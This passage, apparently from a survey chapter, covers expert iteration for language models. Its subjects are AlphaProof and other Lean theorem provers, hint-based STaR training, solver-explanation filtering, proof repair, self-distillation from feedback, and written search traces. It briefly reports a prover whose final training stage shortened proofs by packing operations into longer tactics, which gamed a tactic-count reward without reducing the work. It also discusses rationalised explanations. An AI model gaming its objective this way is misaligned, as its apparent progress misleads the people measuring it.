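As training went on, AlphaProof needed far fewer simulations to reach a given solve rate. The final network solved about 30 per cent of past IMO problems with 300 simulations, which earlier versions could not do even with vastly more.

For example, suppose a proof takes five tactics, and the policy gives the right one probability 0.1 at each state. Six samples at one state include the right tactic 47 per cent of the time, so six samples at each of the five states contain the whole proof only 2 per cent of the time. If training raises the probability to 0.5, these figures become 98 and 92 per cent. Tactics that earlier searches found by trial and error are now among the network's first suggestions. Jones measured the same trade-off between training and search in Hex. The network's value estimates also improved during training, and the published curves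 do not separate this effect from that of better tactic suggestions.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, followed this process in an open system modelled on AlphaProof, with a network of 1.7 billion parameters. Its reinforcement learning had five stages. These measurements are for 151 miniF2F problems that the system could solve at all three points in training:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After stage 4 | After stage 5 |
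|---|---|---|---|
| States in the search tree, mean | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |
| Tactics per proof, mean | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Characters per tactic, median | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Time to run a tactic, median | 12.0 ms | 15.2 ms | 43.2 ms |

The tree shrank mostly in the first four stages, while tactics hardly became longer. This is good evidence that the network had learned to find proofs with less search. In the last stage, the tree shrank only a little more, but the typical tactic's length and running time both almost tripled. The training target counts tactics, so combining several operations into one tactic makes a proof look shorter without reducing the work.

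AlphaProof's proofs can be compressed in the same way. Its proof of problem 2 from the 2020 IMO has only two tactics. The first states a case of the inequality between weighted means, and the second passes it to `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for nonlinear inequalities, which completes the proof.

After training, the REAP system gained little from a larger search. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 188 of the 244 miniF2F test problems using up to 512 simulations per attempt and 195 using up to 8,192. With the larger limit but no value estimates, it solved 193. The value network mattered more in HyperTree Proof Search, which solved 57.4 per cent of new Metamath theorems with one and 52.2 per cent when trained and run without one.

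### Problems without an opponent

A prover has no opponent that improves along with it, so if its list of theorems is fixed, it eventually proves the ones within its reach, and the rest provide no proofs to learn from.

DeepMind's main remedy was to produce many statements. A version of Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, often translating the same problem in several ways. This took about 100,000 TPU days, more than the 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning stage.

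The translations were often wrong, with 60 per cent of first attempts correct on a test of 50 IMO problems. Mistranslations are still useful for training because each is a precise statement that can usually be proved or disproved. For example, a translator might turn "n² > n for every whole number n above 1" into a statement about all whole numbers. That is false for 0 and 1, and AlphaProof can learn from disproving it.

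AlphaProof tries to disprove statements in half of its attempts. A disproof is a proof of the statement's negation, so Lean checks it the same way. This also helped at the 2024 IMO, where some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and AlphaProof disproved 99 per cent of the wrong ones for problem 1 and 98 per cent for problem 2, but only 7 per cent for problem 6.

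A scheduler chooses the next statement to attempt. New statements and those with mixed results get a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.1 if a statement remains unsolved after eight attempts, and to 0.001 after twelve proofs in a row. The search budget grows with each recent failure, from 250 simulations to as many as 16,000. As a result, the system continues to produce both successful and failed attempts, much as a player both wins and loses against an equal opponent.

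Kripner and Straka (2026) reproduced this kind of loop on a small scale in *NanoProof*, with about 97,000 statements and a network trained from scratch. Their scheduler also gives less weight to theorems that the prover has solved with a single tactic, since no shorter proof exists. The system solved 50.8 per cent of the miniF2F test set within 16 attempts. It solved more than HyperTree Proof Search did and used about one-ninetieth of the computation, although the two tests used different versions of Lean and different search budgets.

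Even 80 million statements may not prepare the network for one very hard problem, so test-time training creates a set of practice problems for each target. Gemini writes simpler and more general versions of the target, along with possible lemmas and analogous problems. It then writes more variants of the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of valid Lean statements for each target. AlphaProof runs its usual training loop on these and the target together, starting from the general network. The variants can supply intermediate steps like those missing from the multiplication experiment with 3-, 6- and 9-digit numbers, but they may not lead to the target.

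A prover can also invent its own theorems. STP (Dong and Ma, 2025), which Wang and colleagues cite as an example of self-play, alternates between making conjectures and proving them. The conjectures take the place of an opponent's moves. Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the conjecture is worth proving, so such a system needs another way to avoid trivial or irrelevant conjectures.

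### Writing the whole proof at once

A language model can also write a complete Lean proof before Lean checks it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover, all from 2025, do this using long reasoning trained with reinforcement learning. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes how reasoning inside the model sometimes replaces explicit search in provers of this generation.

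Kripner and Straka point out that a model that writes the whole proof has to infer how each tactic changes the proof state, because Lean does not show it the intermediate states. But they add that this approach lets developers use a strong general language model without building a search program or preparing data for it.

REAP lists miniF2F results for small provers of both kinds. Each had 32 attempts per problem, except BFS-Prover-V2, whose score is cumulative.

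| Prover | Parameters | Method | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL | 1.7 billion | Whole proofs | 76.6% |
| REAP | 1.7 billion | Tactics with MCTS | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | Whole proofs | 75.6% |
| Kimina-Prover | 7 billion | Whole proofs | 78.3% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | Tactics with best-first search | 82.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | Whole proofs | 84.6% |

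Of the two smallest provers, the one that uses tree search scores 3.3 points higher. However, each REAP attempt can run 8,192 simulations, and a separate model with 8 billion parameters suggests useful theorems from Mathlib. When a simple rule-based program replaced that model, REAP solved 75.8 per cent, slightly less than Kimina-Prover-RL. Among the larger provers in the table, one that writes whole proofs has the highest score.

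AlphaProof still had a large lead on harder problems in 2025. It solved 27.9 per cent of PutnamBench-test with 2 TPU minutes per problem, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3 per cent. On miniF2F, Seed-Prover matched AlphaProof's best score of 99.6 per cent.

An exact checker does not prevent the loss of variety seen in other training with policy gradients. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten correct Lean proofs. In each round of sample-and-filter, the model wrote four new versions of each proof, and the training data kept the shortest valid one if it was at least 20 per cent shorter than the original. The researchers compared three such rounds with two rounds followed by a variant of GRPO. The table shows the average reduction in length:

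| Training | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-and-filter | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| With GRPO | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

GRPO was better with one attempt and sample-and-filter with 32.

Gu and colleagues chose this task because provers rewarded only for correctness can write extremely long proofs. Seed-Prover's proof of Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO has 4,357 lines. AlphaProof's reward of −1 per tactic discourages long sequences of tactics, but not long individual tactics.

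Some recent methods combine features of both approaches. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model that writes whole proofs, using Lean's reports on each tactic to get information about individual steps without a tree. *VERITAS* (2026) builds a tree out of rejected proofs. It keeps the steps before the first error, once Lean has confirmed them, and uses the state they reach as a new starting point, so a long proof with one late mistake still contributes to the search.

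### Provers in 2026

The best systems have now solved most of the established benchmarks. On the 2025 Putnam Competition, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). AxiomProver solved eight by the end of the competition and the other four in the following days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

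*Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several systems that had solved all 672 Lean problems in PutnamBench by September 2026. One of them, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, took about six hours and cost $74 per problem on average, with a maximum cost of $1,469. Its proofs contained about 18 lemmas each.

At least one leading system still uses tree search. Harmonic's Aristotle, which performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO, combines MCTS with informal reasoning. Axiom Math instead describes AxiomProver as an ensemble of agents. Other developers give a general language model access to Lean's tools without specially training it.

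Researchers have shifted their attention to research problems. Aristotle and AxiomProver have both formalised solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős. AlphaProof Nexus, a newer system from DeepMind, writes proof code in marked regions of a Lean file. *h1* (2026) compares its own prover with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problems. Both succeeded on five, but every attempt by the h1 prover on the sixth exceeded Lean's time limits.

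These results do not show how much tree search contributes, because the systems also differ in their language models, tools and compute. Wang and colleagues add that the strongest provers are hard to study independently because access to them is limited. In 2026, Kripner and Straka still described as an open question whether search with a small model can compete with a large general model at equal compute.

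## Hints, feedback and longer reasoning as the expert

If a model trains on all of its own answers, without a filter, nothing changes on average. The expected value of ∇ log π(y|x) over a model's own answers is exactly zero. An expert therefore has to know something, or compute something, that the apprentice does without. AlphaZero's search does more computation than its network, and a filter on final answers knows the answer key. Other experts for language models differ in what they add:

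| What the expert adds | Example | Can it help with a new question? |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | The model explains an answer it can see | No |
| A solver's decision | The model explains a poker program's move | Only if the solver can run |
| Feedback | The model repairs a proof that Lean rejected | Only if the checker can run |
| More computation | The model tries several approaches in one long text | Yes |

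### Showing the model the answer

Sample-and-filter learns nothing directly from a problem the model never solves. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, addressed this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for each training problem.
2. The program keeps the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
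3. For each failed problem, the program marks the correct answer in the prompt and asks for the reasoning again. It keeps the new text if it ends in that answer.
4. The program deletes the hints and fine-tunes the original pretrained model on everything it kept, as if the model had needed no help.

One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model then only has to explain that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout.

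The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday questions with five options each. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Final answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, the last result almost matches the 73.0 per cent scored by a GPT-3 model 30 times as large that was trained to answer directly. Hints supplied reasoning for 8.5 per cent of the training problems in CommonsenseQA, but for only 0.5 per cent in GSM8K. This makes sense because it is easier to explain an answer like "grocery cart" than to work out which calculation leads to the number 31.

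Hints helped most on addition problems, where the model had to write out its working. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent. Hints also let the model make progress on sums of several lengths at once, whereas without them it learned each length only after mastering the one before.

Sampling more answers at a higher temperature was not a good substitute. It produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and models trained on them did worse than models trained without the extra samples. Havrilla and colleagues later sampled successfully at temperature 1, so GPT-J's weakness may have been part of the problem.

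### Explanations written after the fact

A hint lets the model reach the right answer on harder problems, but it also stops the filter from removing unsound reasoning. Suppose a model answers questions with five options each. Half the time it reasons soundly and picks the right option. The other half of the time it writes something empty, such as "the answer must fit the question, and this one does", and picks the right option by luck 20 per cent of the time. Without a hint, 83 per cent of the accepted texts are sound. With a hint, both kinds of text end in the right answer, so the filter accepts them all and only 50 per cent are sound.

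Zelikman and colleagues found this kind of empty argument among their model's correct answers. It is a rationalisation, a justification for a conclusion the writer already had. An apprentice that imitates it learns to sound convincing, but on a new question it has no hint about which option to justify.

A stricter filter can test whether an explanation helps someone who has not seen the answer. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, built such a filter to turn the moves of game solvers into written reasoning. For each position in a simplified poker game, a solver provides near-optimal probabilities for each action. The student model, Qwen3-8B, sees a rough description of them, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight explanations. The program scores each explanation z by

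Δ(z) = log p(y|x, z) − log p(y|x)

where x is the position and y is the solver's action. If the student gives that action probability 0.2 after its own reasoning and 0.6 after reading z, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. The ratio inside the logarithm is the Q/V of success conditioning, with "success" meaning that the student chooses the solver's action.

The program keeps at most two explanations per position, and only those with positive scores. Given only the position, the student then learns to write these explanations, each followed by the solver's exact probabilities. In the expert iteration baseline, the student explains its own choice without seeing the solver's, and the program keeps the two attempts whose probabilities come closest to the solver's.

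In a poker variant with 47,040 decision points, exploitability (how much a perfect opponent could gain) was 0.16 for LeAct and 0.44 for expert iteration. LeAct also beat expert iteration head-to-head in a much larger game. Choosing explanations by score gave better results than choosing them at random.

The scores do not fully rule out rationalisation, since an explanation that ends with "so folding is best" would also make folding more likely. Explanations that quoted the solver's exact probabilities did not score higher, but that test would not detect a conclusion given in words. Results on new positions are better evidence, because the student has to write its explanation without help. On card ranks absent from training, LeAct's distance from the solver was 0.72, compared with 2.07 for expert iteration, though LeAct's distance was only 0.04 on familiar ranks.

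LeAct's lead over expert iteration also depends on training its student on the solver's probabilities. When the student learned its own probabilities instead, exploitability rose to 1.06, worse than expert iteration. The explanations helped only when combined with the solver's decisions.

### Repairing failed attempts

An error message reveals less than an answer, and a program can often produce such a message for a new problem too. A successful repair can serve as training data in two ways. If it is treated as a first attempt, the input is the problem alone and the target is the repaired version, so the apprentice has to produce it without seeing the message. If it is treated as a repair, the input also includes the failed attempt and the message, so the apprentice learns to fix failed attempts, a skill it can use whenever a checker is available.

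Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, trained Lean provers to repair wrong proofs. They found that very different wrong proofs often produce the same error message. Three messages accounted for 52 per cent of one prover's errors on miniF2F, so a repair learned on one theorem has a good chance of helping with others.

The first training examples pair a wrong proof with a correct proof of the same theorem, both written by the prover. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes an analysis that leads from the wrong proof to the correct one. This is again an explanation after the fact, but Lean has checked the correct proof. In the expert iteration stage, the prover then keeps repairing its latest failed proof until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. This stage produces equal numbers of repair examples, taken from successful chains of repairs, and direct examples, taken from theorems the prover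 proves on the first attempt.

The final datasets contained 19,400 examples for an 8-billion-parameter prover and 22,400 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Using a search that chooses between starting again and repairing an earlier proof, the provers achieved the best published PutnamBench results for their sizes at comparable budgets. Before this training, more independent samples had stopped helping the smaller prover, which solved 10 PutnamBench problems with either 64 or 256 attempts at each.

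Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, used repairs in both ways. Their task is to turn a programming problem into a formal specification and write a program for it. The specification states precisely, in Lean, which outputs are correct. A large model, Kimi-K3, wrote the first examples. At the first attempt, 34.8 per cent of the problems passed every check. After up to 18 rounds of repair, 97.7 per cent did, so almost two-thirds of the finished examples needed feedback. Most of the repairs took no more than two rounds.

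The accepted versions became targets for first attempts, and the rejected ones became inputs for repair. These and data from expert iteration on further problems made up 19,492 training examples. Fine-tuning on them, followed by reinforcement learning, raised a 9-billion-parameter model's pass@4 for specifications from 0.7 to 82.7 per cent. Much of that gain may come from imitating a stronger model, an effect the result does not separate from that of the repairs.

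Failed attempts can also become new problems. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) store a model's earlier attempts and use a policy gradient to train it to revise them, rewarding each revision by how much it improves on the stored version. The program more often selects attempts whose revisions vary most in their results. Each revision can itself be stored and revised, so the model practises long chains of revisions one step at a time, much as a Go program can search from any stored position. The trained models kept improving their answers over more revisions than they had typically made in training.

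### A model that teaches itself from feedback

Repair requires the model to write a new attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, instead use feedback to grade the old attempt, token by token. Their method, SDPO, uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the question x and writes an answer y. The teacher is the same model with the feedback f added to its prompt. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then reduces

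L = Σₜ KL( π(·|x, y_<t), π(·|x, f, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the answer up to token t. The update changes only the student's side, since otherwise the teacher could learn to ignore the feedback. The effect is a policy gradient in which each possible token has its own advantage:

A = log π(token|x, f, y_<t) − log π(token|x, y_<t)

In one example, the student writes a Python function that returns `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose that after `range(1, n` the student gives `+` a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The advantages are then −1.5 for `+` and +2.1 for the bracket. Earlier tokens get advantages of about 0 because the student and teacher agree on them. GRPO would give every token in the failed answer the same negative advantage.

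On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages and failed tests as feedback, Qwen3-8B improved from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent with SDPO and to 41.2 per cent with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues also tried the version closest to sample-and-filter, in which the teacher writes its own answers and the student imitates the correct ones. This version reached 42.7 per cent and needed twice as many generated answers per step. As in DAgger, it seems to help if the teacher comments on the situations the student itself reaches.

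The teacher also improves as the student does, because they share weights. The student's best score was 50.6 per cent with a slowly updated teacher and 48.8 per cent with a fixed one, so most of the gain did not require updating the teacher. When the teacher always used the latest weights, training became unstable and the student's best score was 36.1 per cent.

A model can learn from feedback before its first success. Hübotter and colleagues took programming problems on which 64 samples had less than a 3 per cent chance of including a correct solution, and updated the model after each failed attempt. The model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

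SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback. It clearly beat GRPO with the larger Qwen3 models, differed only slightly from it with the smallest, and did worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that SDPO scored 2.3 and 7.1 points below GRPO on two benchmarks for agents that deal with customers or operate apps. They added a second task, in which the model predicts how the environment will respond to its action, and this version beat GRPO by 4.1 and 3.6 points. MuZero also learns to predict the consequences of its moves, but it uses the predictions in a search.

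### When the teacher knows too much

Many versions of self-distillation show the teacher a complete solution instead of an error message. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how much this helps. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model continued from points in its own failed answers, it reached the right answer 37 per cent of the time without help, 61 per cent with the final answer in its prompt and 77 per cent with the full solution. With an unrelated solution, it succeeded 32 per cent of the time, so the benefit came from the solution's content.

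The student can't copy all of this advantage. Suppose that at a certain point half of the reference solutions use induction and half use contradiction, and the question gives no clue which. The teacher, which sees the reference solution, gives probability 0.95 to the method used there. The student can at best match the average, 0.5 for each method, and further training cannot remove the remaining difference.

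Learning from a teacher that knows the answer can also remove useful hesitation. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), such a teacher stops hesitating, and models trained to reason at length lost up to 17 per cent of their accuracy, in relative terms, when they learned from it. A student that imitates the teacher's confidence may stop checking its work, although it still needs to. The review attributes the loss to the type of information the teacher has rather than to self-distillation itself.

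Larger models may also gain less from seeing a solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) took about 150 points where an answer had gone wrong and let either the student or the teacher, which could see the solution, choose how to continue. The teacher's choices raised the success rate from 57.4 to 63.1 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 73.7 to 74.3 per cent for one with 4 billion. For a model with 8 billion, the rate fell from 80.5 to 79.3 per cent.

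This seems to contradict Hübotter and colleagues, who found that gains grew with model size. But the larger models in the audit already recovered from most of the errors, which left little to improve. The teacher in the audit also saw a reference solution that might have little to do with the student's approach, whereas an error message refers to what the student wrote.

### Search written as text

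The remaining kind of expert adds no information. It writes more before it answers, tries an approach, checks it and goes back if it fails. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do this in Countdown, a version of Game24 in which the target number varies. A simplified trace for the puzzle with 3, 3, 8 and 8 would read:

```
Numbers: 3, 3, 8, 8. Target: 24.
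Try 3 × 8 = 24. Left: 24, 3, 8.
Try 24 + 8 = 32. Left: 32, 3. No solution.
(other attempts from 24, 3, 8)
Go back to 3, 3, 8, 8.
Try 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3. Left: 8/3, 3, 8.
Try 3 − 8/3 = 1/3. Left: 1/3, 8.
Try 8 ÷ 1/3 = 24. Target reached.
```

Simple search programs generated 500,000 such traces using 12 different strategies, and only 57 per cent ended in a solution. A 250-million-parameter model trained on all of them, including the failures, solved 51.3 per cent of new problems, compared with 25.7 per cent for a model trained on 500,000 direct solutions. Three rounds of sample-and-filter added about 5 percentage points to the first model's result, and a policy gradient method added about 6. The improved models solved about 36 per cent of a set of training problems on which the original search had failed, and 4 per cent of a set that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

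However, the model that searches writes far more text per problem. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation, which let the direct model make many independent attempts. The direct model now did better in Countdown, while the model that searches did better in hard Sudoku puzzles.

The result in Countdown arose partly because the backtracking model had learned to copy the search program, including its mistakes. It needed many tries on the same problems as the program, whereas the direct model usually found a solution within ten attempts. Another reason is that the traces spelled out every step. When Qin and colleagues left out one step of each search, the backtracking model did about as well as the direct model.

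But training with GRPO, a policy gradient method, helped the backtracking model find better ways to search and raised its accuracy at every budget. The direct model became more accurate with one attempt but less likely to succeed with many, the same loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues measured. Imitating a fixed search can therefore be a good way to start training even if it is a poor final strategy.

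Hints can also improve a written search. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) takes a model's failed search, inserts the next step of a known solution where the model missed it, deletes what followed, and lets the model continue from there. The resulting text still looks like the model's own search, including its wrong turns, so it is easier for the model to learn than a perfect solution presented without any search.

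Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn a less fixed form of search. Their training rewards the final answer, and they develop habits such as checking a result or trying another approach. Jiang and colleagues note that this works only to the extent that the base model already shows such habits, so developers may first fine-tune it on selected examples of reasoning.

### Learning to answer without the working

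In AlphaZero, the apprentice learns to choose in one evaluation the move that the search needed hundreds of evaluations to find. Most reasoning models do not learn to shorten their reasoning in this way, because they train on the long reasoning itself and learn to write more of it. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to add this step in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. The title uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow, deliberate thought (System 2) and fast, automatic thought (System 1).

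One method runs a slow procedure several times on questions without known answers. If the results agree often enough, it keeps the final answer, discards the intermediate steps and trains the model to give that answer directly. As with other training on majority votes, the model can learn a mistake it makes consistently.

This worked for several procedures. One removes irrelevant or biased material from a question before answering it, another rephrases the question first, and a third splits the evaluation of a text into parts. Yu and colleagues report that the trained models gave better results than the original model's direct answers and used less computation than the slow procedures. Some did better than the procedure they learned from.

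The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models* reports that distillation did not work for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out each step of a solution, with complex mathematics as the main example. A likely reason is that a network does a fixed amount of computation per token. It can learn to ignore an irrelevant sentence within that limit, but each step of a ten-step calculation depends on the result of the one before. Writing out the steps provides the extra computation and a place to store the results.

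Language models may still be able to compress part of their search, since Qin and colleagues' model could skip one written step. Game networks also compress search only partially, since AlphaGo Zero's network remained far weaker without search.

### Is long reasoning the missing search?

Long reasoning and MCTS both branch, evaluate partial results and return to earlier points. They do these things differently, and written reasoning has no counterpart to some parts of MCTS:

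| | MCTS | Long written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | Tries several moves from one position | Starts another approach in the same text |
| Evaluation | Averages values or final results | Relies on the model's judgement or a written check |
| Return | Restores the earlier position exactly | Refers back to it, with the failed attempt still in the context |
| Statistics | Counts visits and results for every move | Keeps no counts unless the model writes them down |
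| States | Follow from the rules or a learned model | Depend on what the model writes, including its errors |
| Exploration | Gives neglected moves a growing bonus | Has no rule that forces the model to try a neglected option |

The best evidence for the claim is that models can carry out all the basic operations of search by writing text. Gandhi and colleagues' model had no program to track its state, yet only 0.8 per cent of its moves between states were invalid, and Schultz and colleagues' chess model could write out small search trees almost perfectly. The failed attempt in the context can even help, because the model can respond by choosing another method. MCTS also adapts to earlier results, but independent samples cannot.

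But a model that can search may not search systematically. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, found that leading reasoning models of the time took invalid steps, returned to options they had already explored and drew conclusions that their own work did not support. They report that the models appeared competent on simple tasks but that performance dropped sharply on complex ones.

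Missed branches could cause such a drop. If a solution depends on ten choices and the model considers the right option 90 per cent of the time at each, it finds the solution 35 per cent of the time. With thirty choices, that falls to 4 per cent. UCT's exploration bonus would eventually lead it to try every option in its tree, but a tree search over text can still miss the solution if the model never proposes the right line.

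Some long reasoning involves no search, so the length of a text is a poor measure of how much searching it contains. Hübotter and colleagues describe a GRPO-trained model that wrote 5,549 tokens on a chemistry question, including "Wait" 25 times and the same calculation four times, and then chose the wrong answer. The SDPO-trained model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Across their science and tool-use tasks, SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and its overall accuracy was 70.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 for GRPO.
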